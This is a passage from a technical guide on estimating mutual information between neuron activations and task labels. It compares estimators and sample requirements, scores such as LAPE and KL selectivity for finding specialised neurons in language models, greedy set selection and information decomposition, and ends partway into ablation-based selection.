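The limit applies to guarantees, so an estimate without one can exceed it and still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 106 nats, using batches of 128. InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling of 4.85 nats and MINE reached 35, but estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies gave 104. That method models the distribution of the data, which is easy for Gaussian data, so the result would be much harder to repeat on data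 with a complicated distribution.

### Growth with the information itself

Estimating high mutual information requires large samples, even in one dimension. Foresti and colleagues illustrate this with a number X spread evenly between 0 and 1. Divide that range into n equal intervals, and let Y be the interval that contains X. X determines Y, so the mutual information is log₂ n bits. A sample with fewer than n points cannot include every value of Y, and an estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution cannot give more than log₂ N bits from N samples. Such an estimator therefore needs at least 1,024 samples to be accurate if the true value is 10 bits, and about a million if it is 20.

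A ten-class label largely avoids this problem because its mutual information with any group of neurons is at most 3.32 bits. With balanced classes, it takes an average of 29 randomly drawn images to include all ten.

Labels have another advantage if the analyst uses a probe, because H(Y) is known from the design of the dataset and only the probe's loss has to be estimated from the sample. McAllester and Stratos show that the average loss on N held-out images approaches the probe's true loss with an error proportional to 1/√N. If the probe never gives any class a probability below 1%, its loss on one image cannot exceed 4.6 nats. By their formula, the average over 10,000 held-out images is then within 0.09 bits of the true loss with 95% confidence. The formula does not cover the gap between this probe and the best possible one. The amount of training data needed to close that gap still depends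 on the number of neurons and how they encode the label.

For a binned neuron, the necessary sample size depends on the number of cells in the table of counts. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives the formula

N = (2/ε²) ln( (2^C − 2)/α )

where C is the number of cells, ε is the acceptable total of the absolute errors in their frequencies, and α is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, an on/off neuron and a ten-class label need about 3,400 inputs, and a neuron with ten bins needs about 14,500. These figures are cautious because they hold for every possible distribution. They also grow in proportion to the number of cells, so a table for ten on/off neurons would need 1.4 million inputs.

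Foresti and colleagues describe two further difficulties that arise with any estimator. The first is that when two variables are strongly related, small errors in the data can greatly change the mutual information. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, an error of 0.0001 in the correlation changes the mutual information by about 0.0005 nats. At a correlation of 0.999, the same error changes it by 0.05 nats.

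The other difficulty is that rare events can contribute most of the information. Suppose 99% of images show no object, the rest each show one of 1,000 equally common objects, and a group of neurons identifies the object perfectly. The group carries 0.18 bits on average, but an image with an object contributes 16.6 bits and an empty one only 0.014. A sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no objects, and the estimate would then be close to zero even if the analyst knew each image's exact contribution.

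### The number of latent dimensions

Estimating mutual information from high-dimensional data may require few samples if a small number of latent (hidden) variables account for the relationship between T and Y. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this with simulated data, using ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 4 bits of information in total. A fixed random network turned the ten first members together into the 500 numbers that made up T, and another turned the ten second members into the 500 numbers that made up Y.

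InfoNCE, with the checks described below, gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. From 16,384 samples it gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a slight underestimate whose interval excludes the true value.

The researchers then spread the same 4 bits over more latent dimensions:

| Latent dimensions | Information per dimension | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 bits | 0.65 | Close to 4 bits from a few hundred samples |
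| 100 | 0.04 bits | 0.23 | Only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 bits | 0.11 | No reliable estimate from about 100,000 samples |

Spreading the same information over more dimensions makes each correlation weaker and harder to distinguish from chance. For Gaussian data with L latent dimensions and total mutual information I, Abdelaleem and colleagues calculate that the minimum number of samples needed to detect any information scales as L²/I when each dimension carries little. With I fixed, ten times as many dimensions therefore require about 100 times as many samples. Their full formula gives a minimum of about 550 samples for 100 latent dimensions and 18,000 for 500, and an accurate estimate needs many more.

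They also tested the method on noisy MNIST, which pairs two different images of the same digit. One image is rotated and rescaled, and the other has a noisy background, so the two share only the digit's identity, which is 3.32 bits of information. From 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. Estimates from smaller samples suggested that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low a value.

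### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Abdelaleem and colleagues ran other estimators on the simulated data with ten latent dimensions and 4 bits:

| Estimator | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with checks | 4.1 bits | 3.7 bits |
| GAN-DIME, which averages a trained critic's scores | 1.14 bits | 3.51 bits |
| LMI | 0.65 bits | 1.6 bits |
| KSG | Far too low | Far too low |
| MINDE, conditional version | Failed | 131 bits |
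| MINDE, joint version | Failed | 412 bits |

The KSG estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, depending on the sample and the number of neighbours, and extrapolating to larger samples did not correct them. The comparison somewhat favours InfoNCE, because the researchers designed their checks for data with few latent dimensions.

Foresti and colleagues, whose wider comparison in July 2026 had no universal winner, included one test that is close to an analysis of activations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and used it to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of 16 or 512 numbers. They then paired embeddings by class so that the true mutual information ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. The largest errors were:

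| Estimator | 16 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 nats | Exceeded the time limit |
| MINE | 0.02 nats | 0.05 nats |
| NWJ | 0.03 nats | 0.05 nats |
| InfoNCE | 0.03 nats | 0.03 nats |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.23 nats | Numerical failure |
| MINDE, joint version | 6.50 nats | Numerical failure |

The joint version of MINDE was wrong by more than 4 nats even when the true value was zero. KSG's success in 16 dimensions is surprising, since neighbour methods often fail beyond about ten. It probably worked because the trained network had already gathered each class into a tight cluster, so an embedding's nearest neighbours nearly always belonged to its own class. WKL, another neighbour method, detected none of the information, and its error equalled the true value in every case.

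The estimators ranked differently in other tests. On raw MNIST images that shared 5 nats of information about brightness, the conditional version of MINDE was off by 0.93 nats and MINE by 2.30. Diffusion models were also more accurate at very high values. With 64-dimensional Gaussian data and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE's estimate was about 100, but it fell to about 50 after a simple invertible transformation that left the true value unchanged. The critic-based methods were accurate on the compressed photographs but failed on the original pixels, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing complex data even for neural estimators.

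Gritsai and colleagues compared MIST with KSG on small samples, in the same range of sizes and dimensions as MIST's training data. MIST's mean squared error was at least about ten times lower than KSG's on the types of distribution in its training data, and about five times lower on other types. MIST needed roughly half as many samples as KSG to reach the same accuracy. KSG's estimates were too low in all but the lowest dimensions.

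MIST outperforms KSG but is still not accurate enough for every purpose. On unfamiliar distributions, its mean squared error was about 8, or a typical error of nearly 3 nats. The true values in this test went up to 40 nats, but an error of nearly 3 nats is larger than all the information in a ten-class label. MIST's intervals were also less reliable on unfamiliar distributions, where the true value was above the predicted upper limit in 27.5% of cases, compared with 4.3% on familiar ones.

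### What carries over to activations

For a class label, the number of samples needed depends more on the number of neurons and the complexity of their relationship with the label than on the log N limit or the difficulty of estimating high mutual information.

The results on latent dimensions suggest that a group of hundreds of neurons can be manageable. Abdelaleem and colleagues found further support for this by estimating the information shared by pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class. The estimate soon settled at about 3 bits when they passed the photographs through an already trained network and trained only the last part of the critic, but it was still rising at about 100,000 samples when they trained everything from scratch. Analysts who study activations are in the first situation, because the network under study has already processed its inputs.

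However, in both CIFAR-10 tests the network had learned to separate the classes that later defined the shared information. The middle layers of a language model may represent grammatical number much less cleanly, spread over many neurons and mixed with other properties. The good results on CIFAR-10 don't show how many samples an estimate would need in that case.

The benchmarks also used mostly continuous data, while ReLU activations contain many exact zeros, so KSG's accuracy on embeddings may not carry over to raw activations without the corrections for ties. Because the benchmarks paired one high-dimensional variable with another, estimating information about a class label is probably easier than their results suggest, and a probe is enough for it.

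A test of feature selection is more relevant to ranking individual neurons. Gritsai and colleagues simulated 32 features, only two of which affected an outcome, and ranked the features by their estimated mutual information with it. MIST identified those two more reliably than KSG or MINE, especially in the smallest samples. A ranking can be correct even if every estimate is too low, as long as the errors are similar for all the neurons.

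### A protocol for checking an estimate

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a series of checks for estimators that use critics:

1. Set aside some of the data. During training, compute the estimate on both the training data and the held-out data after each pass. The held-out value normally rises and then falls as the critic begins to memorise its training pairs. Stop at the highest held-out value, and record the training value from the same pass.
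2. Start with a separable critic of length k = 1, and increase k until the estimate stops rising.
3. Divide the data at random into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10. Repeat the estimate on each part, and average the results for each γ.
4. Plot the averages against γ and fit the curve a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ². If |a₂/a₁| is more than 0.1, the curve is not straight enough. Drop the largest γ and fit it again.
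5. If the curve is still not straight when only the values up to γ = 5 remain, report that the estimate has failed.
6. Otherwise, fit a straight line and extend it to γ = 0, which represents an infinitely large sample. Report that value with its prediction interval.

The last steps resemble the extrapolation for single neurons, since γ is inversely proportional to the size of each part. Li and colleagues used the same idea for thousands of brain cells and found that the corrections were small. Each document's tokens should stay in the same part, as in any other division of the data.

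Step 1 records the training value even though critics overfit their training data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is usually too low, because the critic was fitted to a different sample, and that stopping early limits the error in the training value. In their simulations, the training value was closer to the truth. However, their argument assumes that the critic is close to the best possible one, and the training value is not a lower bound. An analyst who needs to show that neurons carry at least a certain amount of information should report a held-out value from a method with a valid bound, such as InfoNCE or a probe.

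The value of k at which the estimate levels off is also a poor guide to the number of latent dimensions. In the example with ten latent dimensions, the estimate levelled off at k = 32. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) found that separable critics systematically overestimate this number, and proposed a hybrid critic that combines the two short lists more flexibly than a dot product does.

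An estimate can be wrong even when the curve is straight enough to pass step 4. This happened in one test with spiral-shaped data, where the true value was 1.02 nats and a critic with 16 units per layer gave 0.69 ± 0.04. A critic with 256 units per layer gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The protocol mainly detects samples that are too small, so the analyst should also repeat the estimate with a larger critic.

The GAN-DIME estimate from 256 samples also passed step 4, although it was 1.14 bits instead of 4. Dividing 256 samples into ten parts leaves about 25 in each, and the estimates from the smallest parts were all close to zero. The fitted line ran above most of these points. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore also treat an estimate as unreliable if the points at high γ are consistently below the line.

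The protocol is simpler for probes. The analyst trains the probe on all the training data, then on halves and quarters, and always computes the bound on the same held-out inputs. Suppose the average bounds are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 bits. These values lie on a straight line that reaches 1.7 bits at γ = 0, so more data would probably help a little. The analyst can report 1.6 bits as the lower bound and 1.7 bits as an estimate of what this type of probe could reach. The plug-in estimate for a single neuron, by contrast, usually falls as the sample grows.

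### Planted dependence and shuffled labels

Real activations rarely come with a known mutual information, but an analyst can create an artificial label for which the answer is known:

1. Compute a random weighted sum of the activations for each input, and note whether it is above or below the median.
2. Make the artificial label positive if the sum is above the median and negative if it is below.
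3. Reverse each label with a probability of 10%.
4. Run the whole estimation procedure on the real activations and the artificial labels.

The correct answer is 0.531 bits, the same as for the neuron that fires on 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones. If the estimate is much lower, the sample is too small or the model is too weak. Reversing 40% of the labels reduces the correct answer to 0.029 bits, which tests whether the procedure can detect a weak relationship. To test for synergy, the analyst can make the label positive when exactly one of two chosen neurons is above its own median. A linear probe will usually miss this relationship. A successful test shows only that the procedure can find relationships of the same kind, but a real label may depend on the activations in a more complicated way.

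Shuffling the labels tests for the opposite error, because the estimate should then be about zero. The analyst has to repeat the entire procedure for each shuffle, including training and the choice of k, since any of these steps can introduce bias. McAllester and Stratos used this check on pairs of English and German sentences and got an estimate of 54.7 bits for real translations and −2.6 bits for shuffled ones. An error of 2.6 bits is small compared with 54.7 bits, but too large for measuring the 3.32 bits in a digit label.

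Two other checks need little extra work. An estimate above H(Y) must be wrong, and the estimate should not rise when neurons are removed from a group. The second check is especially useful for MIST, because Gritsai and colleagues found that its estimates did not reliably satisfy the data processing inequality.

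## Turning estimates into a list of neurons

Ranking neurons by their information about one task variable puts general-purpose neurons near the top along with specialised ones. A neuron that carries 0.30 bits about a text's language and 0.28 bits about its topic outranks one that carries 0.15 bits about language and 0.01 bits about topic, though it is hardly specialised in language. To find neurons that specialise in the encoding sense, the analyst has to compare each neuron's information across task variables or across the classes of one variable.

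### Comparing task variables

The simplest score is the neuron's information about the chosen variable minus its information about another variable, or minus the highest of its values for several others. The two neurons above score 0.02 and 0.14 bits, which reverses their order. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) mention a similar use of differences to judge how cleanly a generative model's internal variables separate the factors behind its data.

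Subtracting one estimate from the other makes sense only if the two are comparable. The analyst should therefore correct plug-in estimates for bias, which inflates the estimate more for the variable with more classes, and then divide each estimate by its upper bound, H(Y).

Related variables cause another problem. If the French documents are mostly about fishing, a neuron that responds only to French also carries information about fishing, so the subtraction penalises it. Conditional mutual information, here the information about language given the topic, avoids this penalty.

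An analyst can also compare ranked lists instead of scores. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by how consistently their output points in the same direction as the total output of their block. To find neurons for a target task such as writing code, it also ranks them on a reference task. In each layer, it goes down the target list, skips every neuron near the top of the reference list, and stops when it has enough. The same filter works for rankings by information, even if the two tasks' scores have different scales. However, it always returns the requested number of neurons, even if fewer are specialised. Its cut-off is also sharp, so if it excludes the top 100 reference neurons, it can still select the 101st.

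### Comparing classes: Kullback-Leibler selectivity

For a variable with several classes, Amjad and colleagues use a score that depends on the neuron's best class. They start from the specific information of a class y, which is the KL divergence between the neuron's activations on that class and its activations on all inputs:

D(y) = Σ p(t|y) log₂ ( p(t|y) / p(t) )

Mutual information is the average of D(y) over the classes, weighted by how common they are. Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity is the maximum of D(y) instead, so it can never be lower than the mutual information. Another of their scores, labelled mutual information, is the highest information the neuron carries about any single yes/no question of the form "is this class y?". For the two idealised neurons in the digit network, the scores are:

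| Neuron | Information about the digit | KL selectivity | Labelled mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only on 7 | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Fires on 5 to 9 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.11 bits |

The neuron for sevens ranks first on both class-based scores, but the scores behave differently as the number of classes grows. With 100 equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class has a labelled mutual information of only 0.08 bits, while its KL selectivity rises to 6.64 bits. KL selectivity therefore suits comparisons between tasks with many classes, but it gives very high scores to detectors of rare classes, for which the analyst has the fewest examples.

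Taking a maximum also adds bias, because it favours classes whose estimates are too high by chance. With ten balanced classes, 1,000 images and on/off activations, an uninformative neuron has an average KL selectivity of roughly 0.025 bits, compared with an average plug-in mutual information of 0.0065 bits. A permutation test accounts for this bias if the analyst recomputes the maximum after every shuffle.

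Rounding activations to on or off can affect KL selectivity more than mutual information. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Amjad and colleagues saw KL selectivity increase from the first hidden layer to the next only when they rounded activations to at least four levels. The ranking of neurons within each layer changed little.

A list based on KL selectivity can also leave out most of the classes. Amjad and colleagues describe a layer in which one class is so easy to recognise that every neuron has its highest D(y) for that class. The top of the list then contains only detectors of that class. They suggest keeping D(y) for every class, so that the analyst can choose some neurons for each.

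### Language activation probability entropy

The best-known score for finding neurons that specialise in a language is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They ran language models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens per language, and calculated the score for each neuron as follows:

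1. For each language k, find the firing rate p_k, the proportion of tokens on which the activation is above zero.
2. Divide each rate by the sum of the rates, so that the results add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these shares. This is the neuron's LAPE.

A neuron that fires in only one language has a LAPE of zero, and one that fires equally often in all K languages has the maximum, log K. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, subject to a minimum firing rate.

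LAPE has a direct link to mutual information. Suppose the K languages are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a token is in language k, given that the neuron fired, is

p(k|fired) = (p_k/K) / (Σ p_j/K) = p_k / Σ p_j

These are exactly the shares in step 2, so LAPE is the uncertainty about the language that remains after the neuron fires. Before that the uncertainty was log K, and log K − LAPE is therefore the information that the event "the neuron fired" gives about the language. The full on/off information also includes the information from silence, and weights each part by how often it occurs:

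I(Z;Y) = P(on) × (log K − LAPE) + P(off) × (log K − H(Y|off))

LAPE leaves out P(on) altogether. If a neuron's firing rates all fall by a factor of 100, its LAPE stays the same while its information drops sharply. Three neurons illustrate the effect, for four equally common languages and a maximum of 2 bits:

| Neuron fires on | LAPE | Information about the language | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
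| 1% of French tokens, no others | 0 bits | 0.005 bits | 0.009 bits |
| 50% of French tokens, no others | 0 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 90% of French tokens, 30% of others | 1.79 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.65 bits |

LAPE rates the neuron that fires on 1% of French tokens as perfectly specialised and the one that fires on 90% as hardly specialised at all. Mutual information reverses the order, with the 90% neuron carrying about 40 times as much. Neither order is wrong. An observer who sees one token learns almost nothing from the 1% neuron, because it rarely fires. But if its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 99% of 500-token French passages and never in any other language, so it would be an excellent French detector for an observer who sees a whole passage.

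The minimum firing rate makes the selection depend on P(on) again, through a sharp cut-off. Tang and colleagues required a neuron's rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. This cut-off removes the 1% neuron, but also the one that fires on half of French tokens, which carries the most information of the three. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds, and reports minimum rates of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B.

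Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, subtract λ times a neuron's highest firing rate from its LAPE. In the table, the 90% neuron overtakes the 1% neuron once λ exceeds about 2, with entropy in bits. They call a neuron language-specific if its rate exceeds a threshold in one language, language-related if it does so in several, and general if it does so in all of them. Their method automatically sets λ to a value that keeps general neurons out of the other two groups.

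Both scores still reduce each activation to on or off. Consider a neuron with an activation of 3 on French tokens and 1 on all others. It is always on, so its LAPE is the maximum of 2 bits, although it identifies French perfectly and carries 0.81 bits about the language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that would find it:

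1. For each neuron, build a histogram of its activations in each language, including negative values.
2. For each pair of languages, measure the area that the two histograms share. Identical histograms share an area of 1 and completely separate ones share 0.
3. Split the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible.
4. Select the neuron if that overlap is below a threshold, and assign it to the languages in the smaller group.

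In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the selected single-language neurons with averages from other languages raised prediction loss in the target language on Wikipedia text. The increase per neuron was 4.9 times as large as for LAPE's neurons, and the difference was clearest for English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suspected that a mainly English model needs few dedicated English neurons. The Llama-3.1-8B results suggest another possible reason: some neurons separate English from other languages by their negative activations, which LAPE treats as inactive.

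Replacing overlap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave nearly the same list of neurons. Amjad and colleagues show that this divergence, with suitable weights, equals the mutual information between a neuron's activation and which of two groups the input belongs to. Mutual information with finely binned activations should therefore find much the same neurons. Measures that depend on the size of the activations, such as the Wasserstein distance, produced different lists.

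With any of these scores, the list depends on which languages the analyst includes. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's list. A neuron that fires equally often in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and in no other language, has a LAPE of 1.58 bits when all three are included and zero when Danish is the only one of the three included. Selecting the lowest 1% of scores yields a list of that length for any network, even an untrained one, so a percentile cutoff cannot replace a significance test.

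### A direct test of ranking by information

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether mutual information finds better neurons than simpler scores do. They used seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes/no features, such as whether a text is in French or a token is a verb. For each feature and layer, they selected the k highest-ranked neurons, trained a new logistic regression probe on them, and measured its F1 score on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the proportion of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the proportion of positive examples that the probe finds). The results below are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each:

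| Ranking method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 4 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference between class means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| Weights of a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 s |
| Direct search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 s |

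The nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information took about 100 times as long as subtracting two means, and the neurons it selected were no better for the probe than those selected by the difference in means.

The test doesn't show that the two methods would find the same neurons in a whole layer, because Gurnee and colleagues saved time by first keeping only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences. That is half of a layer in the smallest model but only 6% in the largest. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 on positive examples, and of 0 or 2 equally often on negative ones. Its mean difference is zero, so it would have little chance of passing the filter, even though its activations separate the two groups perfectly.

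The probe would have missed such a neuron anyway. With one neuron, logistic regression can only set a threshold and predict "positive" on one side of it, so it cannot separate the middle value from the two extremes. A fairer test for mutual information would rank every neuron and use a probe that can handle several ranges of activation. The mean difference is still a sensible first screen for features that neurons signal by firing more or less strongly.

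Mutual information also does slightly worse than the weights of a larger probe as the number of neurons grows. With eight neurons, its F1 is 0.886, compared with 0.906 for the probe weights. This is probably because mutual information scores each neuron separately, whereas the larger probe learns the weights of all the candidates together.

### Choosing a set of neurons

The k neurons with the highest individual scores can all be copies of one another. Suppose a layer has two identical neurons that fire on 90% of positive inputs and 10% of negative ones, and a third that fires on 80% and 20%. The copies carry 0.531 bits each and the third neuron 0.278 bits. Selecting the top two by score picks both copies, which together still carry only 0.531 bits. One copy and the third neuron together carry 0.64 bits if they respond independently within each class.

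The chain rule of information shows how to avoid this:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁)

A neuron's contribution to a set is its conditional information given the neurons already in it. In greedy selection, the analyst first picks the neuron with the most information, then repeatedly adds the one with the largest contribution, stopping when that contribution is too small to be useful. In the example, the remaining copy adds nothing and the third neuron adds 0.105 bits.

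Greedy selection avoids checking every possible set, of which there are far too many. A layer of 768 values has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. However, greedy selection can miss synergy. In the earlier synergy example, neither neuron adds any information until the other is in the set, so the procedure may pick neither.

Even greedy selection takes a lot of computation with ordinary probes. After choosing one of d neurons, the analyst has to train d − 1 probes to find the next, and nearly as many for each neuron after that. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) solved this with a probe that needs training only once. The method fits a multivariate Gaussian to the activations for each class. Deleting the entries for some neurons from a Gaussian's mean and covariance leaves the exact Gaussian for the rest, so one fit gives a probe for every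 possible set of neurons. At each step, the method adds the neuron that most increases the log-likelihood of the correct labels, which is the same as lowering the cross-entropy and so raises the lower bound on mutual information.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) points out that this method assumes that activations are Gaussian and that a greedy ranking is good enough. ReLU activations violate the first assumption because many of them are exactly zero. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also compares sets of neurons by a lower bound on mutual information, and notes that retraining a probe for each set would give the tightest estimate but is infeasible. A practical compromise is to use a fast score to narrow a layer to a few dozen candidates, then retrain probes for the greedy steps.

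### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition separates the effects that make a set differ from the sum of its neurons. For two neurons, it divides their joint information about Y into redundancy R, synergy S, and unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of the neurons provides:

I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Subtracting the first two lines from the third gives S − R. This is −0.531 bits for the two identical neurons above and +1 bit for the pair in the synergy example. A result near zero could mean that the pair has neither redundancy nor synergy, or about equal amounts of both. Greedy selection uses the conditional information I(T₂;Y|T₁), which equals U₂ + S. It therefore counts a neuron's unique information and its synergy with neurons already in the set, but not its redundancy with them.

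Unique information is a stricter test of specialisation than mutual information, because a neuron passes only if other neurons do not provide the same information. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) uses the decomposition to describe two ways a network can learn two tasks. The network can use a separate group of neurons for each task, which relies on unique and possibly redundant information, or it can share neurons between the tasks and distinguish the tasks through synergy. Ranking single neurons works much better for the first arrangement.

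There are three equations and four unknowns, so the analyst needs a separate definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common definition that sets R to the smaller of I(T₁;Y) and I(T₂;Y). This is standard for Gaussian variables but can give odd results elsewhere. Suppose four classes are equally common, one neuron fires on classes 1 and 2, and another fires on classes 1 and 3. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the class, and together they carry the 2 bits needed to identify it. The rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, although it seems natural to say that each neuron provides its own bit. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but Riedl and Rosas note that some of the requirements behind them are incompatible. Anyone reporting redundancy or synergy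 therefore has to state which definition they used.

The number of terms is the other obstacle. Two neurons need four, but Ehrlich and colleagues give 7,579 for five neurons and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas list four ways round this:

- calculate only the terms of interest;
- use a reduced decomposition whose size grows in proportion to the number of neurons;
- decompose many small groups, such as pairs or triplets, and combine the results;
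- calculate one number for the balance between redundancy and synergy, such as the O-information.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, decomposed the activity of every pair of attention heads in several language models. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers. The decomposition describes how the heads' activity predicts their own later activity, not a labelled task variable, so it identifies heads that work together but doesn't show what they specialise in. It also misses synergy that needs three or more heads, because it only covers pairs.

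Ehrlich and colleagues summarise the decomposition of information about a label as representational complexity, the average number of neurons that must be read together to obtain a piece of that information. It is 1 for two identical neurons and 2 for the purely synergistic pair. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with activations limited to a few levels, complexity fell during training and from one hidden layer to the next. Single-neuron rankings should therefore miss less information about the label in the later layers of such networks.

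### Judging the ranking separately from the probe

Researchers often check a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons, and treat high accuracy as evidence of a good ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this can confuse the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A good probe may perform well even with badly chosen neurons, and low accuracy may be due to a poor probe even when the ranking has picked the best neurons.

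They studied the 768 values that represent each word in a multilingual version of the language model BERT. These are not MLP neurons, but the problem is the same. With nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as number and gender, and three layers, they had 156 cases. They compared three rankings:

- by the weights of a linear probe;
- by greedy selection with the Gaussian probe;
- by the differences between class means, with no probe.

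They also reversed each ranking to put the supposedly worst neurons first, and added a random ranking. They tested all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

In almost half the cases, the original rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with random or reversed neurons beat the linear probe with its own top neurons, and sometimes the opposite happened. The Gaussian probe did well partly by memorising which words had which labels. It did badly when few of the informative values had a Gaussian distribution, and adding neurons could lower its accuracy.

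The comparison is fair only if every ranking is tested with the same probe. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe performed better with the Gaussian method's neurons than with its own when the sets were small, and the reverse was true when they were large. Gurnee and colleagues also trained the same type of probe for every ranking, so their table compares the neurons themselves, though only by the information logistic regression can use. Reversed and random rankings take little compute to test and are worth adding to any such comparison.

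The quality of the probe can also distort the ranking itself. Greedy selection passes over an informative neuron if the probe models its activation pattern badly, because adding the neuron then barely improves the probe. When neurons are ranked by probe weight, two identical neurons can share the weight that either would have alone, and both may then rank below a less informative neuron. High accuracy in any of these tests shows only that the neurons encode the information, and Antverg and Belinkov's rankings came out in a different order when they tested which neurons the model used.

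### Stability of the list

A list of neurons also varies with the sample. For the neuron that carries 0.531 bits, the plug-in estimate from 1,000 independent inputs typically varies by about 0.03 bits between samples. If two neurons have estimates of 0.53 and 0.52 bits, their order is therefore mostly chance, and so is which one makes the list if the cut-off falls between them.

To measure stability, the analyst can split the documents into two halves, make a list from each, and count the neurons that appear in both. Two random lists of k neurons from a layer of M have k²/M in common on average. For lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 768, that is about 13, so an overlap of 20 would be poor. Antverg and Belinkov used the same baseline to compare lists for different languages. When they ranked neurons by mean differences, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French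 had 70 in common.

Greedy lists often look less stable than they are. If a layer has two nearly identical neurons, a small change in the sample can determine which one the procedure picks, and the later picks may then change too. Antverg and Belinkov's greedy lists rarely agreed across languages. When two lists differ, it is better to compare how much information they carry on the same held-out data. Two lists with few neurons in common may carry almost the same information, in which case neither identifies the only neurons that matter.

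Wang and colleagues rank neurons by a cautious lower limit on the score instead of its average, so neurons with erratic scores rank lower. If the score is mutual information, a neuron with an estimate of 0.30 bits and a standard error of 0.10 has a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.14 bits. A neuron with an estimate of 0.25 bits and a standard error of 0.02 has a limit of about 0.22 bits, so it ranks higher. For text, the standard errors should come from resampling whole documents.

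The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high, because random error helped put them at the top of the ranking. An analyst who selects neurons using one half of the documents should therefore report the mutual information estimated on the other half.

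## Selecting neurons by ablation

Ablation ranks neurons by how much worse the network performs without them. Like a ranking by information, this ranking favours general-purpose neurons unless the analyst compares several tasks. It also depends on the value that replaces the ablated activation and on how the rest of the network responds.

### The procedure

1. Choose a behaviour and a metric. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer flips. The margin, which is the network's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one, can change on every test item.
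2. Choose the replacement value, such as zero, the neuron's mean or its activation on another input.
3. Decide whether to remove neurons one at a time or in groups.
4. Choose other tasks as a contrast.
5. Run the network with and without the neuron on the same test items. The damage, D, is the drop in the metric on each task.
6. Compare the damage to the target task with the damage to the others.

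A simple specialisation score is

S = D(target) − average D(other tasks)

The index from Meyes and colleagues divides this difference by the sum of the two terms. The examples below, in percentage points of accuracy, show how the two scores differ:

| Neuron | Damage to target | Average damage to others | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
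| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3.00 |

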